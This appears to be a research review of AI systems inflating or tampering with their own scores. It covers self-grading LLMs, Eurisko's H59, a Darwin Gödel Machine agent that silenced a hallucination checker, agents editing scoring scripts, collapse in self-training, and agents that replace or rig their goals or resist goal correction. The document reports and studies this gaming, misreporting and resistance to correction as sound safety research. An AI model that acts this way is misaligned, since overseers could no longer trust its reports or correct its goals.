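A model gains nothing by inflating its own score if honest work can also earn 1, as when it gets every sum right. The incentive to inflate is greatest where honest scores are low, either because the task is hard or because the scoring rule gives low marks to good work.

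Even when all three premises hold, the proof describes the best policy, which an agent may not learn. Training can reinforce only actions that the agent has tried. If the library agent has a one-in-a-million chance of editing the timing script in any run, it has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 training runs without editing it.

But a model that can read code doesn't have to find the action by chance. The agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) can come across exploitable parsers, metadata files and benchmark scripts through normal exploration during a task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ordinary instructions that did not mention hacking. They found various kinds of reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of attempts at narrower ones.

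### An experiment with self-awarded grades

To test the dominance argument, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

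The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model wrote an answer and received the answer's true score as the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was the reward. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from using the model's grade as the reward.

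Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training method, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of recent ones and makes the model's output more likely if the reward was higher. If recent grades average 0.7 and the model gives itself 0.9, training makes both that grade and the accompanying answer more likely, however bad the answer is. The running average then rises, so later grades must be even higher to exceed it.

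The effect was clearest in Llama's summaries. The reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95, while the true score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and true score were both about 0.20, so the model that graded itself also wrote worse summaries.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. They treat the 0.55 as overconfidence, since inflating the grade earned the model no reward in that case. The other 0.37 comes from the model controlling its reward, which could have led to higher grades, worse summaries or both.

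Even the 0.55 may overstate the model's overconfidence, because ROUGE gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference. If a model gave a decent summary 0.75 and ROUGE gave it 0.20, the inflation would be 0.55 even though the model's grade might be fair. The 0.37 difference between conditions is more reliable because this mismatch affects both.

On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade was not the reward, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that models turn to inflation sooner when a task is ambiguous. Low honest scores could also lead models to inflate sooner on summaries, since a model with an honest reward of about 0.20 can gain about 0.80 by inflating its grade. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right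 while inflating its grades, which is consistent with the point that the reward doesn't favour bad answers.

The experiment tested only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three short tasks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about current systems. A larger model might not inflate its grades, or might inflate them more subtly. The experiment also made it very easy for the model to discover how to set its score, because it had to write a grade in every round. An agent working in a folder of code would first have to find out which file determines its score.

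### Eurisko's rule H59

More than forty years ago, a program found a way to raise its own score. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a system that chose tasks from its own agenda and tried to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from set theory to chip design. Eurisko stored each heuristic with a number called its Worth, between 0 and 1000, which reflected how useful the heuristic had been. It tended to prefer heuristics with a higher Worth, and it used heuristics to create and change other heuristics.

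One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first understand why it was doing so well, so he monitored it and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is a case of tampering with inputs, because H59 falsified a record used to calculate Worth but did not change the calculation itself. Lenat investigated because the score was so high. A heuristic that had taken credit for fewer conjectures and stopped at 700 might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

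Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also change any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. To stop H59, this protection has to cover the list of discoverers as well as the formula for Worth.

Eurisko also exploited loopholes in a score it didn't control, with better results. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game, and they won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100 and the ship could keep fighting. This would not help a real navy, but Lenat's goal was to win the tournament. Eurisko could not record a victory for itself, so it had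 to produce fleets that beat their opponents under the rules. Lenat also reviewed its work about every 12 hours of running time and removed heuristics he thought were invalid.

### A hidden checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, all built around a fixed language model. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own program, and tests the new version on programming tasks. In the main experiment, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

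In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the agent's program put a marker in its log whenever it really used a tool. A checker looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would suggest it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks.

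In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. Its program had stopped writing the markers, although the instructions said not to change them, so the checker found nothing even though the model's fault remained. The agent with the second-highest score, 1.67, had partly solved the problem. Its line of descent had tried several approaches, including removing invented tool calls from the model's text.

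A system that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps both agents, but it favours high scorers when it picks which to modify, so an agent with a falsely high score tends to have more descendants. Comments in the altered code describe the change as a switch to a more structured log, so the agent may not have been trying to defeat the checker. A selection rule based on the score rewards the change whatever the agent intended.

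Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code, but they don't give rates. Hiding the code therefore seems to help, but it was not enough here, because the agent's program produced the log that the checker read. An agent can break a checker this way without knowing how the checker works. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could include a part that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the agent can't modify, which resembles the protected code in Eurisko.

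### Separating the score from the agent

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents improve machine-learning programs in a folder that also contained the scoring script. When the agents could edit the whole folder, they changed the script in about half of the ordinary runs without being told to. The researchers then calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the folder, which the agents' edits did not affect. This stopped agents from obtaining false scores by editing the script, but it increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

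There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of one half. The language models were small, and any edit to the script, even a harmless one, counted as an attempt to tamper with it. Atinafu and Cohen also pooled the results of two agent designs that they had run equally often, so the combined rate would be exactly one half if one design always edited the script and the other never did. However, when the agents could edit the script, the reported scores were often well above the true ones, so at least some of the edits inflated the score.

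Even when the script is protected, an agent can get a false result in other ways. When Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, the clean copy stopped every attempt to change the score but none of the attempts to train on the test data. They had to block access to that data as well, although the ordinary agents never tried to use it. The maintainers of the software library would likewise have to protect the sample file, the computer's clock and any log the script reads, as well as the timing script itself.

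Engineers could also try to penalise tampering before it happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests basing rewards on the future states an agent anticipates, not only on its present state. A reward function can't penalise an agent that has replaced it, but it could give a low reward to a plan that would replace it. For this to work, engineers must be able to read the agent's plans, and the agent must not be able to misreport them.

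Another approach is to let the agent grade its own work but keep the grade out of its reward, as Africa and Ting did in their honest condition. This removed the extra inflation, but the agent remained overconfident because nothing in the training rewarded accurate grades. Engineers could reward accuracy by subtracting (g − q)² from the reward, where g is the grade and q is the true quality. If q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best grade for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 0.7. But somebody has to know q for at least a sample of the answers, so the agent's grades can't entirely replace outside judgement.

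Africa and Ting doubt that keeping the grade out of the reward would be enough for more capable models. A model with information about how people use its grades might inflate them to gain trust, to influence whether a company deploys it, or to affect which of its outputs become training data. Their experiment did not test this, but researchers could tell a model in some runs that its grades will determine whether it is deployed, tell it in others that nobody will read them, and compare the grades.

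Inflation can return through the choice of training data even if the model knows nothing about how people use its grades. Suppose engineers ignore the grades during one round of training, then keep only the answers with grades above 0.9, along with those grades, as examples for the next round. The examples will include generously graded answers as well as good ones, so the next model will tend to give higher grades. The same could happen if the library's maintainers gave more computing time to the copies of the agent that reported the most success, and then trained the next version on those copies' work.

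## When a model's own verdict stands in for correctness

Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades because the grade they wrote was their reward. Engineers can instead reward the model's answers, using its own judgement or the agreement among several of its answers to choose which to reward. This is self-training, in which a model trains on scores or labels it produced. The model can no longer get a high reward just by writing a high grade, but its reward still contains no outside information about which answers are right.

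### The argument for self-training

Self-training would save engineers from collecting correct answers, which are expensive to obtain and don't exist for unsolved problems. The argument that it can work is that a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, so its verdicts contain information that its typical answer lacks. Training on the verdicts would transfer that information to the answers, and the improved model could then judge a new batch and repeat the cycle.

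The generation–verification gap measures how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it with two probabilities. Acc_gen is the probability that a single answer is right. For Acc_ver(n), the model writes n answers to the question, a rule picks one of them, and Acc_ver(n) is the probability that the picked answer is right. The gap is

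Acc_ver(n) − Acc_gen.

If single answers are right 40% of the time and answers picked from n attempts are right 70% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points. Picking at random gives a gap of zero. Good judgement doesn't help on a problem the model never solves, because all n answers are wrong.

The gap depends on the task and on how the model judges. A completed sudoku can be checked in a minute, but checking a history essay can take as much knowledge as writing it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B solve school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, then judge its own answers. The model accepted about 96% of its right answers, but also 65% of its wrong ones. As a result, 28% of the answers it accepted were right, only a little higher than the 21% of all its answers that were right.

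### Judgement, votes and confidence

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. In Zhou's version of this method, the model writes several answers to each question and judges each one without seeing the correct answer. The system then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and trains the model to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The new model answers and judges the next batch of questions.

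Majority-vote reward scores answers by how the model most often answers a question, instead of using a judge. In each round of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions. A program extracted the final answers and found the most common one for each question. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, the rest earned 0, and the system updated the model on these rewards. The method assumes that independent attempts are more likely to agree on the correct answer than on a mistake. It also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

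A confidence reward can score a single answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Self-certainty measures how far these distributions are, on average, from giving every token the same probability. Other versions reward low entropy, which also means the model strongly favours a few tokens. Still others reward the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in it.

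The formula used to measure confidence affects what the model learns. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.35. A 50-token answer with 0.95 per token has a total of 0.08, although the model was more certain of each token. Rewarding total probability therefore favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that bias but favours repetition, because a model copying its last sentence is nearly certain of every next token. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observed that models rewarded for total probability wrote ever shorter answers, while models rewarded for low entropy padded theirs with repeated text.

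### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" ten times. It gives the correct answer, 408, four times and six different wrong answers once each. Because 408 is the most common answer, it wins the vote, and all ten answers are rewarded correctly. The generation–verification gap is positive here because the model's errors are spread over different answers.

Now suppose the question is: "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?" The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents. If the model makes the same mistake, it might answer 10 cents six times, 5 cents three times and $1 once. The vote then gives the wrong reward to nine of the ten answers, since only the $1 answer correctly gets 0.

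Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give a formula for the resulting update. In the simplest case, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, which the model converts into a probability. A round of training changes the score of answer a in proportion to

(share of the samples giving a) × (reward for a − average reward).

| Answer | Times given | Change under the vote | Change under the true reward |
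|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 6 | +0.24 | −0.18 |
| 5 cents | 3 | −0.18 | +0.21 |
| $1 | 1 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

In the multiplication example, the vote also raises the leading answer's score by 0.24, but this time that answer is correct. The average reward is 0.4 for the multiplication question and 0.6 for the bat-and-ball question, so the model receives more reward on the question it gets wrong more often.

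He and colleagues work out what happens if this continues. In their analysis, the reward competes with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy. If training went all the way to the optimum in each round, a majority answer with probability p would end the round with probability

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of "10 cents" would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97 over three rounds, while the probability of "5 cents" would fall from 0.30 to about 0.02. Each round of real training moves the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way.

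Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. But when two answers start close, chance can decide which one takes over. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulations, with eight samples per round, the answer that started second eventually won 30% of the time. The outcome was usually settled long before the model became certain. In experiments with language models on multiple-choice questions, they counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. Where they continued training for 300 rounds, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another answer.

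A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes it harder for a correct minority to recover. It measures each reward's distance from the group's average in standard deviations. If a share v of the answers belongs to the majority, each majority answer gets a weight of +√((1 − v)/v) and every other answer gets −√(v/(1 − v)). The weights are +0.82 and −1.22 with a majority of 60%, and +0.33 and −3 with a majority of 90%. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that training therefore penalises a dissenting answer more heavily as a false consensus grows.

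The same scaling gives a large boost to an answer that wins with only 20% of the votes, assigning it a weight of +2. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes giving an answer positive reward only if it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This protects a model that is guessing, but not one that confidently makes the same mistake every time.

### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. With each set, majority-vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy at its peak. On two of the sets, that peak was about as high as the peak from training with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved with correct answers.

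On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 rounds and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. After 1,200 rounds, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. The reward depends on agreement with the majority answer, so when all 32 attempts give the answer 1, each earns full reward. A model that gives the same answer to every question therefore earns as much reward as one that solves them all.

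He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent such a collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, total probability and two versions of entropy. They varied the number of samples, the batch size, the sampling temperature and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The model declined most slowly when trained with majority vote or self-certainty, but even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 rounds, or four passes through the data.

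The starting model matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority vote helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first and then collapsed after 500 rounds. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

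Rahman and colleagues link these failures to reasoning that doesn't support the final answer, which was common in Llama's mathematics. They trained a Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, after which majority-vote training improved it. Majority-vote training did not improve the model when the reasoning was removed from those solutions. The worked solutions had correct final answers, so the successful self-training came after substantial outside supervision.

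### Answers that become more convincing

Zhou's experiment shows a collapse that would be harder to notice, because the answers did not become absurd. In this hidden-anchor audit, Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and kept them out of the judge's prompt and the training. Any rise in the judge's pass rate without a matching rise in accuracy must therefore come from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

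On 1,319 test problems, training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one of the three runs, the original judge would have accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. After training, only about 21% of the accepted answers were correct, so the judge's verdicts had become almost useless for finding good answers. The wrong answers that passed looked well organised but contained arithmetic errors, and they had not become longer. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers after training.

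Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

The possible damage depends on how often the model is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate exceeds accuracy by

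(1 − a)F − aM,

which can't be more than 1 − a. At an accuracy of 0.20 the most it can be is 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 0.84 at the start and the excess was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after that training, but there were few of them. Zhou had suppressed the reasoning deliberately, to create more errors for the training to exploit. The figure of 0.94 therefore shows how badly self-judging can fail, not how it usually performs on school mathematics.

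Changing the order of the judge's work nearly solved the problem. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer as part of its check, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. With this order, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake on its own. Using this judge for the training reward also prevented the inflation.

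This remedy works only on problems the judge can solve. In Zhou's test, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the answering model got wrong, presumably because the judge could work them out while the answering model had to reply immediately. Such a judge would normally reject a correct solution to a problem it can't solve, because its own answer would be different.

### How wrong votes can still help

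Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a wrong majority doesn't always make a model worse, despite what the bat-and-ball example suggests. All questions share the same parameters, so training can't adjust the score of each answer to each question separately. Each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch. In practical batches, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

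The effect on the update depends on whether the errors from different questions add up. Suppose each of 256 questions contributes 1 unit in the direction that improves the model, for a total signal of 256 units, but the majority answer is wrong on 77 of them, and each of those also adds an error of 5 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and sum to about 5 × √77, or 44 units, which turns the update by only about 10 degrees. If they all point the same way, they sum to 385 units, which is larger than the signal.

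Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five Qwen and Llama models. They compared updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two updates point the same way. After correcting for noise from the limited number of questions, they estimated a cosine between 0.997 and 1.013 for the majority-vote and true-reward updates. Values above 1 come from estimation error, so the two directions were indistinguishable. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The majority-vote update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

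They also deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced the cosine to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way turned the update slightly against the correct direction. A self-certainty reward had a cosine of 0.90, perhaps because it favours confident answers on every question. This may help explain why self-certainty failed in all of Rahman and colleagues' settings.

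This is strong evidence that a wrong label does less harm than it seems to, but it covers only individual updates early in training. For the full training runs, which used only Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues report results up to round 20, long before the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Over nine rounds, errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The share of test problems on which the most common of 64 answers was correct also rose less with majority vote (from 74.7% to 77.2%) than with the true reward (to 84.5%).

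Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show that a good initial direction isn't enough for majority-vote training to succeed. Wilson and colleagues found that the model's majority-vote update pointed the right way, but majority-vote training failed to improve it in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different problems, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The collapse also fits Wilson and colleagues' explanation. Once a model begins to answer 1 to everything, its errors on different questions become related and reinforce one another.

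### Delaying the collapse

To keep the early gains, Shafayat and colleagues tried, among other methods, computing all the majority votes once with the starting model. The model then can't raise its reward by making its new answers agree on something else. This kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed votes pushed the model in the right direction much more weakly than fresh ones. Both results could be true if fixed votes slow learning but prevent the drift.

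Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected without correct answers by choosing the questions on which the starting model's answers agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. They caution that longer training could still cause a collapse. In a similar run on the third of the questions that the starting model most often got right, the average reward soon settled near 0.9, which left little to learn.

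Very small sets of questions can also be safe. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 questions of a mathematics competition, its answers to each question became nearly identical, but accuracy stayed high. Once all the answers to a question agree, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. With thousands of fresh questions, there is always more disagreement to remove, and the easiest way for the model to remove it is to give the same answer to every question.

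Other methods change the reward or the update. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote with a measure that also considers the model's confidence and how similar its lines of reasoning are. Across seven models and five benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority vote, and it took 54% to 70% fewer rounds to reach the level where majority vote stopped improving. This makes self-training more efficient, but the extra information still comes from the model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes updating the model only on its reasoning, not on the text of its final answer, so that training can't directly reinforce one popular answer.

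### Adding a few correct answers

A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training, which these internal signals can't. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with correct answers, and stopped training when the model's accuracy on them peaked. At that point, its accuracy on other tests was close to its best. Stopping there preserves the gains already made but doesn't fix the flaw in the reward.

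*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trains a model by asking an evaluator a general question, such as "Is the answer correct?", and using the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes" as the reward. When Qwen3-4B-Base was both model and evaluator, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward used correct answers.

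When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator, but not the model, the correct answer on a random share of the questions. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

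The logarithm may explain why so few answers were enough. Take some made-up probabilities. When the evaluator doesn't know the correct answer, suppose it gives a bluff a "Yes" probability of 0.99 and an honest solution 0.90. The rewards are the logarithms, −0.01 and −0.11, so bluffing scores higher. When the evaluator does know the answer, a wrong solution might get a probability of 0.0001, for a reward of −9.2. If the evaluator knows the answers to 10% of questions, bluffing averages −0.93 and honest work −0.10. If it knows 1%, both average about −0.10. A rare, severe penalty can therefore outweigh a small, frequent gain. If the reward were the probability itself, being caught on 1% of questions would lower a bluffer's average reward by at most 0.01.

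The model must also be unable to tell which questions have known answers, or it could work honestly on those and bluff on the rest. Rentschler and Roberts also applied their method to more open-ended tasks, but they used school mathematics, where each problem has one correct number, to test the effect of adding correct answers. A known answer to one arithmetic problem is a good guide to whether bluffing works on another, but it is little help in judging an agent's research plan.

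### More ability or more reliability?

He et al. trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. The model began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. But these were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already inclined towards the correct answers.

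Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. By round 20 of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance alone would produce. The training therefore did more than make the model repeat its old majority answers. However, the correct answers may already have been minority answers before training, so this result doesn't show that the model became able to solve any problem it previously couldn't solve at all.

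Most of the improvement was in reliability. On 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points when the model answered once, but by only 2.6 points when its most common answer out of 64 was used. Training with correct answers raised these accuracies by 26.2 and 9.9 points. After ten rounds, models trained by either method were about equally likely to produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts at the difficult problems. Rentschler and Roberts' rise from 30% to 90% was so fast that it probably also came mostly from eliciting abilities the model already had.

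Reliability is valuable because a user usually sees one answer, not the best of 64. Self-training can provide it when the starting model is fairly accurate or makes scattered mistakes, and when engineers stop early, train on few or easy questions, or include some correct answers. An open-ended target rarely meets these conditions. If an agent makes ten different proposals for improving a software library, a program has no matching answers to count, and a judge can't work out a single correct proposal to compare them with. The agent would have to rely on what looks good to it, as Zhou's judge did before it had to commit to its own answer.

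## When the standard changes along with the goal

An agent that sets its own goals can also replace them, and each new goal brings a new rule for judging success. Suppose a charity asks an agent to cure a disease. After a year of failed experiments, the agent replaces "cure the disease" with "write a report on the disease". It finishes the report in a week and records its first success. A higher success rate can therefore mean that an agent has improved, or only that it has switched to easier goals.

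### The old standard and the new one

By the old standard, the change achieved nothing, because a report cures nobody. By the new one, it was a complete success. The same conflict arises with almost any change of goal. Let u and v be the old and new standards, each of which gives a score to every course of action. Let a be the course that scores highest under u, and b the course that scores highest under v. It follows from these definitions that

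u(a) ≥ u(b) and v(b) ≥ v(a).

So if the agent was already doing the best it could by its old standard, moving from a to b can't be a gain by that standard or a loss by the new one. This holds for any u and v. It would also have held if the agent had started with the report and moved on to the cure.

A medical student who leaves to teach music faces the same problem. Her move is a step backwards if she counts patients treated, but progress if she counts pupils taught. Selling insurance would also be progress if she counted policies sold. Most people would want to know why she changed before judging the change. Perhaps she always wanted to be useful, and found that she was poor at medicine but good at teaching. Then only her beliefs changed, and the move serves her original aim. Or perhaps she came to love music and stopped caring about medicine, so what she wanted changed too.

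The agent's report could also serve its original aim. If the report would raise the chance of someone finding a cure from 1% to 2%, the agent has a good reason to write it even by the old standard. But the report is then a subgoal, and finishing it counts only as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a cure, not as a cure. An agent that kept writing reports nobody read would be pursuing the subgoal for its own sake.

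### The Gödel machine's rule

One rule is to let the old standard decide. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a routine for acting in the world and a formal description of its hardware, its software and whatever it knows about its environment. It also has a utility function, a formula that scores its future prospects, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. A second routine searches for proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

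utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search.

Because continuing to search could lead to any later rewrite, the machine doesn't make a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better. A more relaxed version of the rule uses ≥, so the machine accepts a rewrite once it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

The machine can also replace its utility function, which is part of its code, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. For example, it might replace a formula that takes an hour to calculate before each decision with a simpler one that takes a second and leads to nearly the same decisions. The charity's agent could adopt "write a report" only if it could prove that the change would improve its prospects of curing the disease.

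This rule prevents the agent from lowering its standard, but also from correcting a bad one. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement according to its utility function, and the machine cannot reconsider it afterwards.

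The proof requirement also makes the machine miss some useful rewrites. Even with unlimited computing power it must ignore some, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine would also miss those it couldn't prove useful in time. An open-ended target causes a problem before the machine can attempt any proof, because nobody has a formula for useful research that could serve as the first utility function.

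Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm uses experience instead of proof. It periodically reviews the changes an agent has made to itself and undoes any that haven't been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine described earlier also relies on tests. Such methods can work without a formula that predicts the future, but the reward has to measure the same thing before and after a change. If the charity's agent earned 1 for a cure last year and earns 1 for a report this year, its rate of reward will rise and the algorithm will keep the change.

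### Three agents that can edit their goals

Whether an agent wants to change its goal depends on the standard it uses to predict the value of the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three idealised agents, each of which can replace its utility function at any step. A hedonistic agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current function and assumes that changing it won't affect its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current function, but foresees how the change will affect its later actions.

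Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the example, suppose each step is one game, a win is worth 1, and the agent wins 60% of games when it tries and 10% when it doesn't care. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents would value their options as follows.

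| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because every future game, won or lost, will then count as 1, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% of its games either way, so it is indifferent and might type the command by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying after typing the command. It expects 0.6 from the current game and only 0.1 from each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it doesn't type the command.

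Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent can always reach the maximum value by adopting a goal that everything satisfies. An ignorant agent has no reason either to change itself or to avoid it. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but it will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The proof doesn't cover wireheading, so even a realistic agent might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

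The hedonistic agent accepts a trivial goal because it judges each change by the new standard, while the realistic agent resists correction because it judges by the old one. If its designers gave the realistic agent the wrong goal and tried to replace that goal, the agent would try to stop them. If they intended its goal to develop as it learned, it would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learned. A medical student who reasoned this way would avoid music lessons in case she came to prefer music to medicine.

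These idealised agents can make any change to themselves, know its consequences, and choose the action with the highest value. A language model agent doesn't make decisions this way, so the theorems are better evidence about which scoring rules encourage an agent to change its goal than about what any current agent will do.

### Learning the goal by asking about it

A designer can also have the agent treat its goal as something to discover, so that revising it can count as learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it, and shows that such an agent may steer what it learns towards a goal that is easy to achieve.

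Suppose the charity's agent is unsure whether its goal is A, "write a report", or B, "cure the disease". It can ask either the treasurer or the head doctor, and it will adopt whatever goal it hears. From experience, it knows that the treasurer says "A" 90% of the time and the doctor 20%. It expects to earn a reward of 10 if its goal is the report and only 1 if its goal is the cure. Its expected reward is then

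asking the treasurer: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

asking the doctor: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

The agent asks the treasurer because it expects more reward from doing so, not because he knows more about what the charity wants. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the agent's actions change which reward function it expects to end up with. The agent would ask the treasurer even if doing so reduced its reward by 5 units under either goal, since it would still expect 4.1 from asking him and 2.8 from asking the doctor. That choice would be worse both for writing the report and for finding the cure.

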